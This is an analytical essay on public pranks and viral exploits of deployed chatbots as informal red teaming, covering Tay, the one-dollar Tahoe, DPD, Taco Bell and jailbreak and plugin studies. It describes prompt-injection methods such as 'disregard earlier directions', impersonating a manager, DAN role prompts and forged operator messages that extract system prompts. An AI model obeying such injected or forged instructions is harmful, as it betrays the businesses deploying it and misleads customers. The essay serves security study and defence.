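# Public pranks and viral exploits as unplanned red teaming of deployed AI

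## What a public exploit of a chatbot is, and what red teaming means

In December 2023, the chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, produced a message accepting a user's offer of one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot* covered this prank and others. A month later, the chatbot of the parcel delivery firm DPD swore at a customer and wrote a poem about how terrible the company was, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*.

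Both are cases of public exploitation, in which users make a live AI product misbehave without the company's invitation, whether as a prank, a protest, research or theft. A viral exploit is a public exploit that spreads widely through posts, screenshots or videos. One post about the DPD bot drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, normally with the owner's permission, and companies pay people to do it. Pranksters and red teamers often type much the same things into a chatbot, so it is reasonable to ask whether pranks also work as testing.

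### How a customer-service chatbot is put together

A modern chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one word or word fragment at a time. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, developers first train the model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, then train it further, partly on people's judgments of its answers, to curb harmful output. The resulting model can do many kinds of tasks, which is why a car dealer's chatbot can write computer code.

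Operators turn a general-purpose model into a dealer's or courier's assistant mostly by giving it more text. They write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads along with the user's messages. In NIST's example, the system prompt tells the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. Retrieval-augmented generation adds text from company documents. For example, when a customer asks about refunds, the software searches the company's files for passages on refunds and adds them to the question.

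Guardrails are filters or rules around the model that block unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. A guardrail can be a simple list of words or a second language model that classifies messages as harmful or harmless. NIST warns that attackers can fool these detectors too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

Some chatbots also have tools, which means the software runs part of the model's output as a command, for example to look up an order, change an address or issue a refund. A bot without tools can embarrass a company or mislead a customer, but it cannot move money. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, estimates in the Centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that once a bot has tools, the possible damage extends to whatever an attacker could do with direct access to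 them.

Often no single company builds all of this. At Watsonville, the dealership was the deployer, the business that shows the bot to customers. Fullpath, a startup, was the chatbot supplier, the firm that built the bot. According to Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*, Fullpath took a model from OpenAI, the model developer, adapted it to car sales, and linked it to dealership systems.

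This division of labour determines who can repair what. Customers saw the dealer's name on the page, but Fullpath shut the bot down there, according to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*. Fullpath's chief executive estimated that several hundred dealers were using its chatbots, Gizmodo Australia reported. A flaw in the shared software could therefore appear on several hundred websites, and one repair could cover them all. A supplier can work around a weakness in the underlying model, but usually only the developer can retrain the model, and other companies' products may have the same weakness.

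### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow someone else's instructions instead of its operator's. It works because the system prompt, the documents and the customer's message all reach the model as one run of text.

In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction into the chat, as the Tahoe "buyer" did when he told the bot how to end its replies. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in content that the model reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it. The model processes that line as an instruction, even though the applicant never uses the recruiter's system. NIST points out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the person using the AI, whereas a direct injection comes from that person.

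A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce what its safety training or rules forbid. A well-known example is asking for dangerous instructions in the form of a short story. NIST classes the jailbreak as one type of direct attack, but different people may be responsible for fixing different direct attacks. A jailbreak often defeats restrictions set by the model developer. The Tahoe offer broke no safety rule, since a sentence about selling a car for a dollar is harmless in almost any other setting. It went only against the dealer's interests, so the dealer or its supplier was responsible for preventing it.

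Web developers once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. They can prevent it with parameterised queries, which mark in advance which part of a request is data so that the database never runs that part as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they don't separate data from instructions and only predict the next token (a word or word fragment). He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He also warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

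The security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan similarly argue in Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026) that vendors can block a particular trick once they know of it, but not the whole class of tricks. They say researchers do not yet know how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them.

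If this is right, a user who finds a phrase that exploits a chatbot has found another instance of a weakness that specialists already know about. The company can still learn which documents and tools its own bot can reach, what the bot will promise in the company's name, and whether any guardrail stopped the exploit.

### What counts as red teaming

The term "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists began using the idea in the 1980s. In a typical case today, a bank hires a team to break into its network and then explain how they did it.

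The meaning of "red teaming" loosened when people applied it to AI. In August 2023 thousands of people at DEF CON, a hacker conference, signed up to test eight language models. Their tasks included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a math problem, or to reveal a fake credit card number. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some experts consider this kind of prompting closer to stress testing than to a simulated break-in. Such prompting doesn't test, for instance, whether someone could steal the model itself.

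Official definitions emphasise organisation. NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with its developers. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, likewise refers to "designated teams". Members of the public can take part, but somebody invites them and collects the results. *Reality Check* (2025) defines public red teaming as ordinary people interacting with AI systems under controlled or "challenge" conditions, and says it turns up failures that experts would not think to look for. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI has a similar category and adds that participants may receive instructions and materials.

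*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reaches a much broader definition by starting from the attackers. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, the researchers interviewed 28 people who were deliberately getting language models to produce things they should not. They began without a name for the activity. Only four interviewees volunteered "red teaming"; six said "prompt engineering", and others offered "alchemy" and "spellcasting". The researchers chose "red teaming" because the attackers were testing limits, meant no harm, and built on tricks they shared with one another, so strangers on Twitter and Reddit were in effect working as a team.

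Many pranksters are red teamers under that definition, but not under NIST's, because nobody structured the exercise and the developer took no part in it. Inie and colleagues recruited among the most active posters, several of them professionals in the field, so their interviews reveal little about the ordinary customer of a parcel firm. There is also a practical reason to prefer the stricter definition, since a company cannot rely on a test whose result it may never hear about. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) identifies the main objective of organised red teams as coverage, a view of the entire "harm surface" of a system, including the dull parts, which no prankster has reason to attempt.

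Some companies invite outsiders to test their systems without organising an event. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws within a stated scope. For example, a retailer might pay for proof that its bot reveals other customers' addresses, but not for proof that it will write a rude poem. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out how a company receives reports of flaws, with or without payment. A simple one might give a contact address and a deadline for the company's reply. Some policies add a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and within the rules.

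### Four kinds of exploiter

People who exploit a chatbot without any such invitation want different things from it. Jokers want amusement or an audience. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed did it at least partly for fun, and one recalled a post that about 100,000 people saw. The software engineer who first led the Watsonville bot away from car sales was browsing the dealer's inventory when he noticed that the bot ran on ChatGPT and got curious.

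The aggrieved customer wants service or, failing that, wants other people to know they didn't get it. Fortune (2024) reported that Ashley Beauchamp, the musician in the DPD case, began provoking the bot after it failed to connect him with a human.

An uninvited researcher tries to show that a weakness exists, out of worry about the harm it could do or for professional reasons. One interviewee in the study by Inie and colleagues said developers had to hear about prompt injection because there were applications they should not build without a fix. Another hoped somebody would hire him to do this work.

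The thief wants something of value: customer data, goods, or the system prompt, which NIST says companies can regard as a commercial secret. There is little direct evidence about thieves. Everyone Inie and colleagues interviewed described themselves as harmless, and the researchers concede that people were unlikely to confess a crime to them. The Autopian does mention a very mild case at Watsonville, where people hoped to get free access to ChatGPT.

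The same act can serve any of the four. A joker who will post the answer, a researcher who will report it and a competitor who will copy it can all send the same request for the system prompt, and the model's output does not depend on who sent it. Aims can also change partway through a conversation. Barrhead News quoted Beauchamp as saying that, out of frustration, "I tried to find out what it actually could do", and the complaint then turned into comedy. The bot's design also matters, because an offer to sell a car for a dollar is a joke if the bot can only write text, but the seller loses money if the bot can also complete the sale.

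A company therefore cannot reliably tell pranksters from thieves by the wording of the prompts in its logs. Their aims make more difference to what they do afterwards. Jokers and angry customers tend to post what they found, a researcher may well report it privately, and a thief has good reason to tell no one.

### From a finding to a test

Majumdar and colleagues say what an organisation has to do with the results of red teaming: track the problems, rank them by risk, put mitigations in place, and verify that the fixes do not introduce new problems. Without that loop, they write, the exercise is merely "performative". They have organised exercises in mind, in which the results go straight to people who expect them. A public exploit begins with a stranger and perhaps a screenshot, so the finding has further to travel before it counts as testing:

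1. Someone finds the flaw.
2. Someone reports it to the company or posts it in public.
3. Someone shows that it is genuine.
4. It reaches whoever can repair it.
5. That party repairs it.
6. Someone checks the repair.

These six steps are the standard for judging public exploitation as a way of testing, and a post with a million views may have completed only two of them.

Several of the steps are harder with a chatbot than with ordinary software. Showing that a flaw is genuine usually means reproducing it. But Inie and colleagues found that most of their interviewees kept no orderly record of their prompts or the output, and that a prompt could stop working within a day because developers kept updating the models. To reach the right party, a customer may have to go from a dealership to its supplier and then to a laboratory that neither the customer nor the dealer has dealt with. Sometimes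 the company can learn of attacks without a report from the finder. Fullpath had logs of every request, so it could read the attacks, including those that nobody posted.

The final check has to include other wordings of the request as well as the original. If a supplier blocks the exact sentence in a viral screenshot, the same request in other words may still work.

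## How ordinary users break a deployed chatbot

### Tay and the remote-work bot

People were breaking public chatbots years before ChatGPT. In March 2016 Microsoft put a bot named Tay on Twitter to chat with 18- to 24-year-olds in their own casual style. It was soon denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *Tay*. Some users had reportedly asked Tay to repeat what they wrote, and it did so under Microsoft's name. Tay worded other offensive replies itself, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016).

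Microsoft did not disclose the flaw. Peter Lee, its head of research, blamed a coordinated attack and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. PCWorld reported a common theory that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated. If so, Tay had two faults, a repeat function that let strangers publish through the bot and a learning process that carried their words into its conversations with other people.

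Tay predated the large language models behind today's chatbots. An early exploit of a bot built on one came in September 2022, when users redirected a Twitter bot that the job site Remoteli.io ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. The bot replied to posts about remote work with positive comments about it. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) describes how users told the bot to disregard its earlier directions, then gave it new ones.

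The bot took responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster, according to Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot to Claim Responsibility*. When a user asked it for a credible threat against the president, it replied, "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". Another user got the bot to reveal its instructions, which Willison (2022) reproduces in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The instructions were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work and to write as "we". The reply about the president follows both the operator's instructions and the user's.

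### The Chevrolet dealer and DPD

The Watsonville exploits of December 2023 began when Chris White, the engineer who had noticed that the dealer's chatbot ran on ChatGPT, tested how general it was. He told Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) that he asked the least car-related question he could think of. He asked for a program to solve equations of fluid flow, and the bot wrote one.

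Other people tried to get low prices from the bot. Chris Bakke told it to agree with whatever the customer said and to call every answer a legally binding offer. VentureBeat reported that he then offered a dollar for a 2024 Tahoe, a model with a list price starting at $58,195. The bot accepted and called the deal legally binding, as he had instructed.

According to The Decoder's *People buy brand-new Chevrolets for $1 from a ChatGPT chatbot*, Colin Fraser posed as a manager at the dealership and told the bot what deal to offer. The bot cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and added a weekend at a luxury resort and a car cover with his initials. Someone apparently then installed a new guardrail, and another user got past it by claiming to be Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A human salesperson would know who the manager was, but the bot had no way to check a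 customer's identity.

The DPD case a month later started with a missing parcel. The bot could not tell Ashley Beauchamp where the parcel was, pass him to a human or give him the call centre's phone number, and he said he was going "round and round in circles", according to Zeus News' *DPD customer service chatbot swears and calls company 'worst delivery firm'* (2024). So he asked it for a joke, and then for a poem about a useless chatbot at a parcel firm. It wrote three verses that described the bot as a "waste of time". Futurism, working from his screenshots, noted that the bot at first declined to swear but did so after two more requests.

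According to Fortune, DPD said that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and that its chat service had used AI for years. TechRadar's *A customer managed to get the DPD AI chatbot to swear* concluded that the update had somehow released the bot from its rules. That can only be part of the explanation, because the bot's first refusal suggests that some restraint was still working, either in the model or around it. The customer overcame it by asking again. The poem required only a bot with no limit on its subject matter, not a broken swearing filter.

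### Taco Bell and the 80% discount

Taco Bell, an American fast-food chain, began putting AI voice ordering into its drive-throughs in 2023 and had it at more than 500 sites by the time videos of its failures spread in 2025. In one video, a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water and "seemingly crashed the system", according to the BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters*. Cyber Daily's *Taco Bell weighs up AI rollback as drive-through ordering delivers mixed results* (2025) reports that he did it to make a human take over, which happens when the AI has trouble with an order.

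Taco Bell's public comments don't explain what happened inside the software. Most likely, nothing checked whether the quantity was plausible before the system tried to process it. If so, this was barely an exploit of AI, because an order for 18,000 of anything would also have tested the upper limits that programmers put on order forms long before there were language models.

The most popular Taco Bell clip, with over 21.5 million views, shows a malfunction rather than an exploit. A man ordered a large Mountain Dew, and the voice system kept asking what he would like to drink with it. Viewers and much of the news coverage group such malfunctions with deliberate pranks, although only the pranks involve anything like an attack. The company says the system has successfully processed two million orders, and it has since expanded to more than 890 restaurants, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s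 voice AI expansion*.

The only source for the last case is a Reddit post of 6 February 2026, in which the owner of a small British shop asked for legal advice. It gives only the owner's side. Hinojosa summarises the post in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*. According to the owner, a customer spent about an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and then to keep raising it. The conversation drifted from arithmetic to percentages, and then to discounts on an imaginary order. The bot offered 25%, later 80%, and generated a discount code.

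The bot had made up the code, and the checkout rejected it. The customer got around this by paying a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typing the code into the comments, where a person would read it. dev.ua, which quotes the post, says the bot could register orders and collect contact details. It had no authority over prices. Whether such a promise binds the shop is a separate legal question.

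### Why these bots are easy to break

The Remoteli.io and Watsonville chatbots sent the operator's instructions and the user's text to the model together, which is what usually makes prompt injection possible. Early attempts to prevent it, several of which Willison collected, had little success.

Before the Remoteli.io prank, the data researcher Riley Goodside had shown that an injected instruction could override a translation prompt. He then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them, but GPT-3 still followed the injected instruction. He next tried putting the user's text inside quotation marks, in a fixed format, so that it would look like data, but Brian Mastenbrook found a wording that got around this too. Other people proposed using a second model to detect attacks. Marco Buono responded with an example in which the malicious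 text also instructed the detector to report that nothing had happened, and the detector did so.

Willison wanted a version of GPT-3 with one input for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already had a model with both inputs, but it was still vulnerable to injection through the data. By April 2023, he thought truly separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current language model architecture. The models in these demonstrations are obsolete, but David C's December 2025 warning concerns the same weakness.

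This weakness is why posing as a manager helped Fraser. The chatbot received his false instructions as text, just as it received the dealer's real ones. The weakness explains less about Tay, where the known problem was that users could choose the bot's words, and probably nothing about the order for 18,000 waters.

A second cause is that the bots would talk about nearly anything. Car dealership staff generally can't solve fluid-flow equations for a customer, but a general-purpose model can, so someone has to restrict what it will answer. Fullpath, the chatbot's supplier, said in a statement to The Autopian that its bot was a limited version of ChatGPT designed to focus on car shoppers, but White still got it to write his program. The site's reporter tried the bot on the Sunday and could get help only with buying a car, though by then Fullpath seemed to have mostly locked it down.

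An older kind of chatbot picks from a menu of fixed answers, so users can't get it to write a rude poem. It also can't do much with a question its designers didn't foresee. Companies buy language models largely to handle those questions, so the broad ability that pranksters use is also part of the product. A supplier can narrow the subject with instructions, but the model receives them in the same stream of text as the user's messages. The supplier can also use a filter outside the model, but the filter may turn away a real customer who phrases something strangely.

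The bots also made commitments that no clerk could make alone. A junior salesperson would need a contract and presumably a manager's approval to sell a new Tahoe for a dollar, but the bot could write that the deal was done without either. The bots at Watsonville and the British shop could promise a deal but had no way to carry it out, which limited the possible loss. Taco Bell's system came closer to carrying one out, since its job was to take orders. The best design in any of these cases was the checkout that rejected the invented code. It was ordinary software that used a list of valid codes, so even an hour of flattery could not have changed the result.

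A manipulated bot can also do more harm if it can post publicly, as Tay and the Remoteli.io bot could. Willison told Ars Technica that if only the person typing sees the output, the worst result is probably an embarrassing screenshot. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues similarly said that a rude reply on a private screen hurts nobody, but that users can trick a social-media bot into insulting other people.

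### Plain English and imitators

None of these exploits required programming. White is a software engineer, but anybody could have typed his question to the dealer's chatbot. The Taco Bell customer only had to talk. Gizmodo quoted Willison as saying of prompt injection that "you need to be able to type exploits in plain English", which he saw as a reason to take it more seriously.

Inie and colleagues call this new in the history of hacking. Attacks on image-recognition models involve tiny changes to a picture and take a lot of technical skill. An attack on a chatbot is a sentence, and so is the result, so an amateur can both carry out the attack and tell whether it worked. Inie and colleagues cite a user study by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people of different backgrounds tried to jailbreak language models. Participants without special training could do it effectively. Those who rated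 their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often, so experience seems to help, though it isn't necessary.

A screenshot of a successful exploit usually shows the request as well as the reply, so anyone who sees it can copy the request. The target is a public web page that is free to use at any hour. After the Remoteli.io exploit went viral, hundreds of people tried it on the bot.

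The Watsonville case shows how quickly this can happen. White posted his screenshots on Mastodon, a social network, on a Saturday. Hours later someone copied them to X, where they spread much further. On Sunday Fullpath received an automatic alert about unusual traffic on one client's website, and its logs showed that people had spent hours trying to break the bot. VentureBeat reported similar incidents at other dealers with the same chatbot.

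After White showed that the bot would discuss subjects other than cars, imitators tried their own requests to see how far it would go. Landymore reports in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1* that one user had it explain the Communist Manifesto. Another got a Chevrolet dealer's bot to recommend a Tesla. The one-dollar Tahoe, the only part most people now remember, was another user's variation on a request for computer code.

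Most of these attempts failed. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Fullpath's chief executive, Horwitz (2023), counted 3,000 attempts to make the bot say silly things and wrote that 99% of them failed. He separately listed "hundreds" of attempts to hack the chat and said they all failed. The company gave The Autopian a more favorable account, saying that there were over 3,000 attempts to hack the bot and that every one was thwarted. Business Insider saw some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often refused silly requests.

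By Horwitz's own figures, about 30 attempts succeeded. A 1% failure rate would look respectable in a test with a few dozen prompts, where the most likely result might be no failures. But if every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and 3,000 make it nearly certain. These figures are only a rough guide because real attempts aren't independent. People copy what has just worked, and the supplier may be changing the bot in the meantime. Still, the calculation shows how a supplier can truthfully say that its bot resisted nearly every attempt while pictures of it failing are all over the internet.

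Professionals also pick up successful prompts from amateurs. A member of a company red team told Inie and colleagues that the team had first used methods from academic research, then started over and did what Twitter users had been doing for six months. Aggregators helped spread these prompts by collecting other people's screenshots into posts with commentary.

### What the exploiters wanted

The interviews by Inie and colleagues are the best evidence on motives, though their subjects were enthusiasts. Twenty-four of the 28 were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to talk. Eight interviewees had doctorates. The interviewees' jobs included penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems at the owner's request), artist, and inventory work at a weed farm. From 1,603 minutes of recorded video, the researchers identified 12 strategies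 and 35 techniques for attacking a model.

Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them said. Another described a kind of trance of trial and error in which he could unintentionally spend an hour or two. A former improvisational comedian treated everything from the prompt to the replies under his post as a performance. Some made jailbreaking a party game, with challenges such as getting the model to suggest crimes, and one set these challenges for friends and family.

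Worry was the other common motive. One interviewee wanted the public to see that these systems "break down immediately" against a clever opponent, because he did not trust the head of OpenAI to keep more powerful ones under control. Several doubted that rude or racist output, which gets most of the press, was the most harmful kind. They were more concerned about misinformation, automated hacking, and how easily someone could get into any system that relies on text.

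The study was not designed to measure how common each motive is, so it gives no numbers. Its account fits White well enough, but not Beauchamp or, if Cyber Daily is right about him, the man who ordered 18,000 waters. Both wanted a human employee and got the company's bot instead. For customers like these, the exploit is closer to shouting "operator" at a telephone menu than to hacking, and a company could prevent some of it by making its staff easier to reach.

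Only the customer with the 80% discount code tried to collect on what the chatbot offered in these six cases. His or her motive isn't certain, because the only account of the hour-long conversation comes from the man who stood to lose the money. The customer could have started by playing with the bot and decided to place an order only when the discount got large enough.

Some users break chatbots for political reasons. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) discusses people who suspect that a social media account spreading propaganda is really a language model. They reply by telling it to drop whatever it was doing and asking for something harmless. In the best-known example, an account with a Russian flag stops arguing about the war in Ukraine and supplies a cupcake recipe. The paper calls this jailbreaking, though it is clearly also prompt injection.

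Here the user wants to embarrass the operator by exposing a bot whose existence the operator has hidden. Day and colleagues argue that this is a peaceful form of resistance. It removes nobody's post, it shows other readers that an apparent crowd may be partly automated, and mistaking a real person for a bot does little harm, because the person will just be confused by the request.

The argument is reasonable, but no measurements are offered to support it, and the cupcake screenshot is unverified. A better bot might resist the instruction and so pass for a human. A real person with a sense of humour might also post the recipe and be mistaken for a bot.

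## What public attacks find and what they miss

### How many people try, and how few publish

Many ordinary users have tried to get round a chatbot's refusals. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 British adults in mid-2024 and questioned 906 who used ChatGPT or something similar at least once a week. About a quarter of them (231) said they had tried to get the chatbot to produce something it had refused. Fun, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and a wish for the information were about equally common motives.

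Some of these attempts were barely attacks. One person said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Still, weekly users made up more than a third of the adults screened, so roughly one British adult in eleven, or several million people, had made such an attempt.

Far fewer people publish jailbreaks than try them. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found 1,405 jailbreaks from December 2022 to December 2023, posted by 803 accounts, after a search of Reddit, invitation-only chat groups on Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The search didn't cover the whole internet, and many of the British users presumably failed or had nothing worth posting. Even so, public posts can only be a small and unusual sample of what people try.

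Most people who posted jailbreaks were amateurs. About 79% of the accounts shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept publishing for more than 100 days, and the busiest shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

### Many copies of a few ideas

Shen and colleagues grouped the 1,405 prompts by wording into 131 families of near-copies. The earliest large family descends from DAN, short for "do anything now", which tells ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. Nine families in ten had fewer than nine prompts each and lasted 42 days on average. The eleven larger ones lasted an average of 208 days and spread across about seven of the 14 sources.

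To test the prompts, the researchers combined five from each large family with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred the model from answering. An early 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak and 69% with one. Five prompts worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

On the now-obsolete version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November 2023, the average success rate of the large families of jailbreak prompts fell to 10%, and their best prompt worked 48% of the time. Adding random typos to a tenth of that prompt's words raised its success rate to 86%. Shen and colleagues also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families. The best of those still worked 87% of the time without changes, and a company that followed only the most popular jailbreaks would have missed it.

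Some users also deliberately hid their prompts from the companies. One family of prompts began on Discord, where users asked each other not to post them on public sites because they might be detected there. The family took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 to reach Reddit.

The writing in public jailbreaks is fairly simple. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six collections of conversations, 2.2 million in all, from ordinary chatbot use, a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations and two testing events at DEF CON. Software scored the text for toxicity, meaning abusive or otherwise offensive language. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's text and the model's reply scored above a threshold, and as a failed attempt if only the user's text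 did. There were about 36,000 successes and 74,000 failures.

Researchers compared users' messages in a sample of 104,000 conversations on twelve measures of complexity, such as variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and how much the text can be compressed. Nearly all the differences between jailbreaks and normal conversations were negligible. The largest was in length, but a random message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from a normal conversation only about 60% of the time. Users' messages also did not become more complex over time.

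Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a practical limit to the jailbreaks people invent, perhaps because human thought and language are limited. They see this as evidence against an endless arms race between attackers and defenders.

Toxicity, which Creo and colleagues use to define a successful jailbreak, is a weak measure because many harmful answers are polite. When Shen and colleagues scored the answers their jailbreaks produced, only 0.01% of the answers to the original DAN family of prompts counted as toxic, so Creo and colleagues' method would count almost none of those conversations as successful. It would also miss the chatbot that agreed to sell a Tahoe for one dollar, but would count a user who insulted a bot and got an insult back.

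The result does fit the cases at Watsonville and DPD, where a plain request or a false claim to be the manager was enough. The public's prompts are no more elaborate than ordinary chat, so any advantage over specialists probably comes from the number and variety of people who try.

### What users of a Korean companion bot tested

Luda was a Korean companion chatbot with the persona of a female college student. It became famous in early 2021, then went offline for a long time after controversy over its answers, including replies to users who had steered it towards hate speech and social issues. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) assembled 609 conversations that users posted as screenshots on a fan forum. Annotators in an earlier project had labelled each one by what the user seemed to be testing.

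In 300 of the conversations, the user wasn't testing anything. Users ran technical tests in 109, probed Luda's opinions on social issues in 70, and tried to "tame" the bot or treated it as a dating game in 59. Another 51 involved hate speech or harassment, and only 20 involved attempts to get private information. The categories overlap somewhat, and the annotators' agreement was moderate, at 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

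People who tried to get private data may have been less willing to post the result, so we can't use these counts to estimate how often this happened. A company that relied on the forum would have seen a lot of flirting and provocation, and very little about privacy.

Sorting the posts automatically would also have been difficult. When Choi and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the purpose of each conversation, its labels matched the annotators' only 38% of the time. It often labelled casual conversation as a test and had difficulty with slang and social context.

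### What researchers found on live websites

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked for weaknesses in chatbot plugins, ready-made software that lets a small business add a chatbot to its website. An early poster, *Wild Chatbots* (Landerer, Martinez and colleagues), reported that 8 of 20 plugins, on over 1,500 websites, had a serious flaw. The full study, *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), covers 17 plugins on 10,417 websites. Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 of those sites, had the flaw.

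The team identified the websites by finding the plugins' code in an archive of web pages, which doesn't prove that a chatbot was running. When they checked 200 sites by hand, 125 had a working chatbot. At that rate, about 5,000 working chatbots had the flaw.

The flaw is in how the plugins handle the conversation history, which the model needs to write its next reply. These eight plugins kept the history in the visitor's browser, sent it back with each new message, and never checked whether anyone had changed it. A visitor who knew how to alter web traffic could rewrite the bot's earlier replies and, in seven of the eight plugins, add messages that appeared to come from the operator.

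Forged messages are a serious problem because developers now train models to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's. The model relies on a label attached to each message, and a forged message can carry the operator's label. Kaya and colleagues tested this by trying to get a simulated sales bot for water bottles to write an unrelated computer program. With a weak system prompt, five OpenAI models wrote the program in 49 of 50 trials when the forged instructions had the operator's label, but never when the same instructions arrived as an ordinary user message. Someone testing those bots through the chat window would have concluded that they were secure. Google's models complied with the ordinary message in over a third of trials.

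The team also tried forged messages on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the system prompt worked 1% of the time, and adding a forged operator message raised that to 56%. Using two kinds of forgery, they got system prompts from 219 of the 300 bots.

A second weakness allows indirect prompt injection. Fifteen of the plugins can copy text from the shop's website so that the bot can answer questions about products, but they don't separate the shop's descriptions from customers' reviews. A competitor could post a review containing instructions to the bot. When a customer later asks about that product, the bot might recommend the competitor's instead. In simulations, these attacks still worked about 5–10% of the time in the safest setup.

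The researchers picked 100 online shops, 36 of which showed customer reviews on their product pages, and asked the bots of those 36 about complaints in the reviews. They planted nothing on real websites. Thirteen bots gave details from the reviews, so they were exposed to the attack, but this doesn't mean that anyone had attacked them. In a smaller check of 28 sites for the poster, Landerer and colleagues reported one bot that such content had already poisoned.

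They also found simpler leaks. One plugin exposed the password-like key to the website owner's paid OpenAI account. Some bots revealed email addresses and details of past customer-service conversations. According to the poster, three plugins on more than 250 university websites exposed whole documents that administrators had uploaded.

### Whether any prank had exposed these weaknesses

Kaya and colleagues write that the forged-conversation flaw "went unnoticed for nearly two years". As far as the public record shows, no prank exposed it. They mention none that did, and none of the famous ones, from Tay to the 80% discount, depended on it. Thieves may have known about it and kept quiet.

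When the maker of the most popular plugin rewrote its standard system prompts in late 2024, the new ones forbade the bot to write computer code. Kaya and colleagues think this was probably a response to abuse that users had reported. Chris White demonstrated the same kind of misuse at Watsonville. An owner who sees a bot writing code for strangers can tell that its instructions are too loose, but not that strangers can forge them.

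The website owners were no better able to notice. None of the eight plugins showed forged messages in the owner's control panel, and most plugins that copied text from the website kept no visible record of which passages the bot had used. An owner who investigated a strange reply would have seen only the visitor's harmless question and the bot's bad answer.

The study shows that thousands of sites can share a basic flaw even while the public plays with their chatbots every day. It didn't compare experts with the public, and the researchers didn't look for the rude poems and absurd promises that users are good at finding.

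### The odds that a report arrives

A calculation with invented numbers helps to separate finding a flaw from reporting it. Suppose people search independently and each has the same small probability *p* of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of *N* people finds it is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, as with the attempts on Fullpath's bot.

Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular flaw in a chatbot. If a company hires 2,000 testers who report everything they find, it has an 18% chance of learning about the flaw. If it instead releases the chatbot to 100,000 users, it can expect about ten of them to find the flaw, and the chance that nobody does is only about 1 in 22,000. But if only one in 20 of the users who find the flaw reports it, the company has a 39% chance of learning about it, so the most likely outcome is that several users know about the flaw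 and the company doesn't.

Hired testers can also spend longer looking. If this makes each tester ten times as likely to find the flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it rises from 18% to 86%. The users would match that only if one in five of those who found the flaw reported it.

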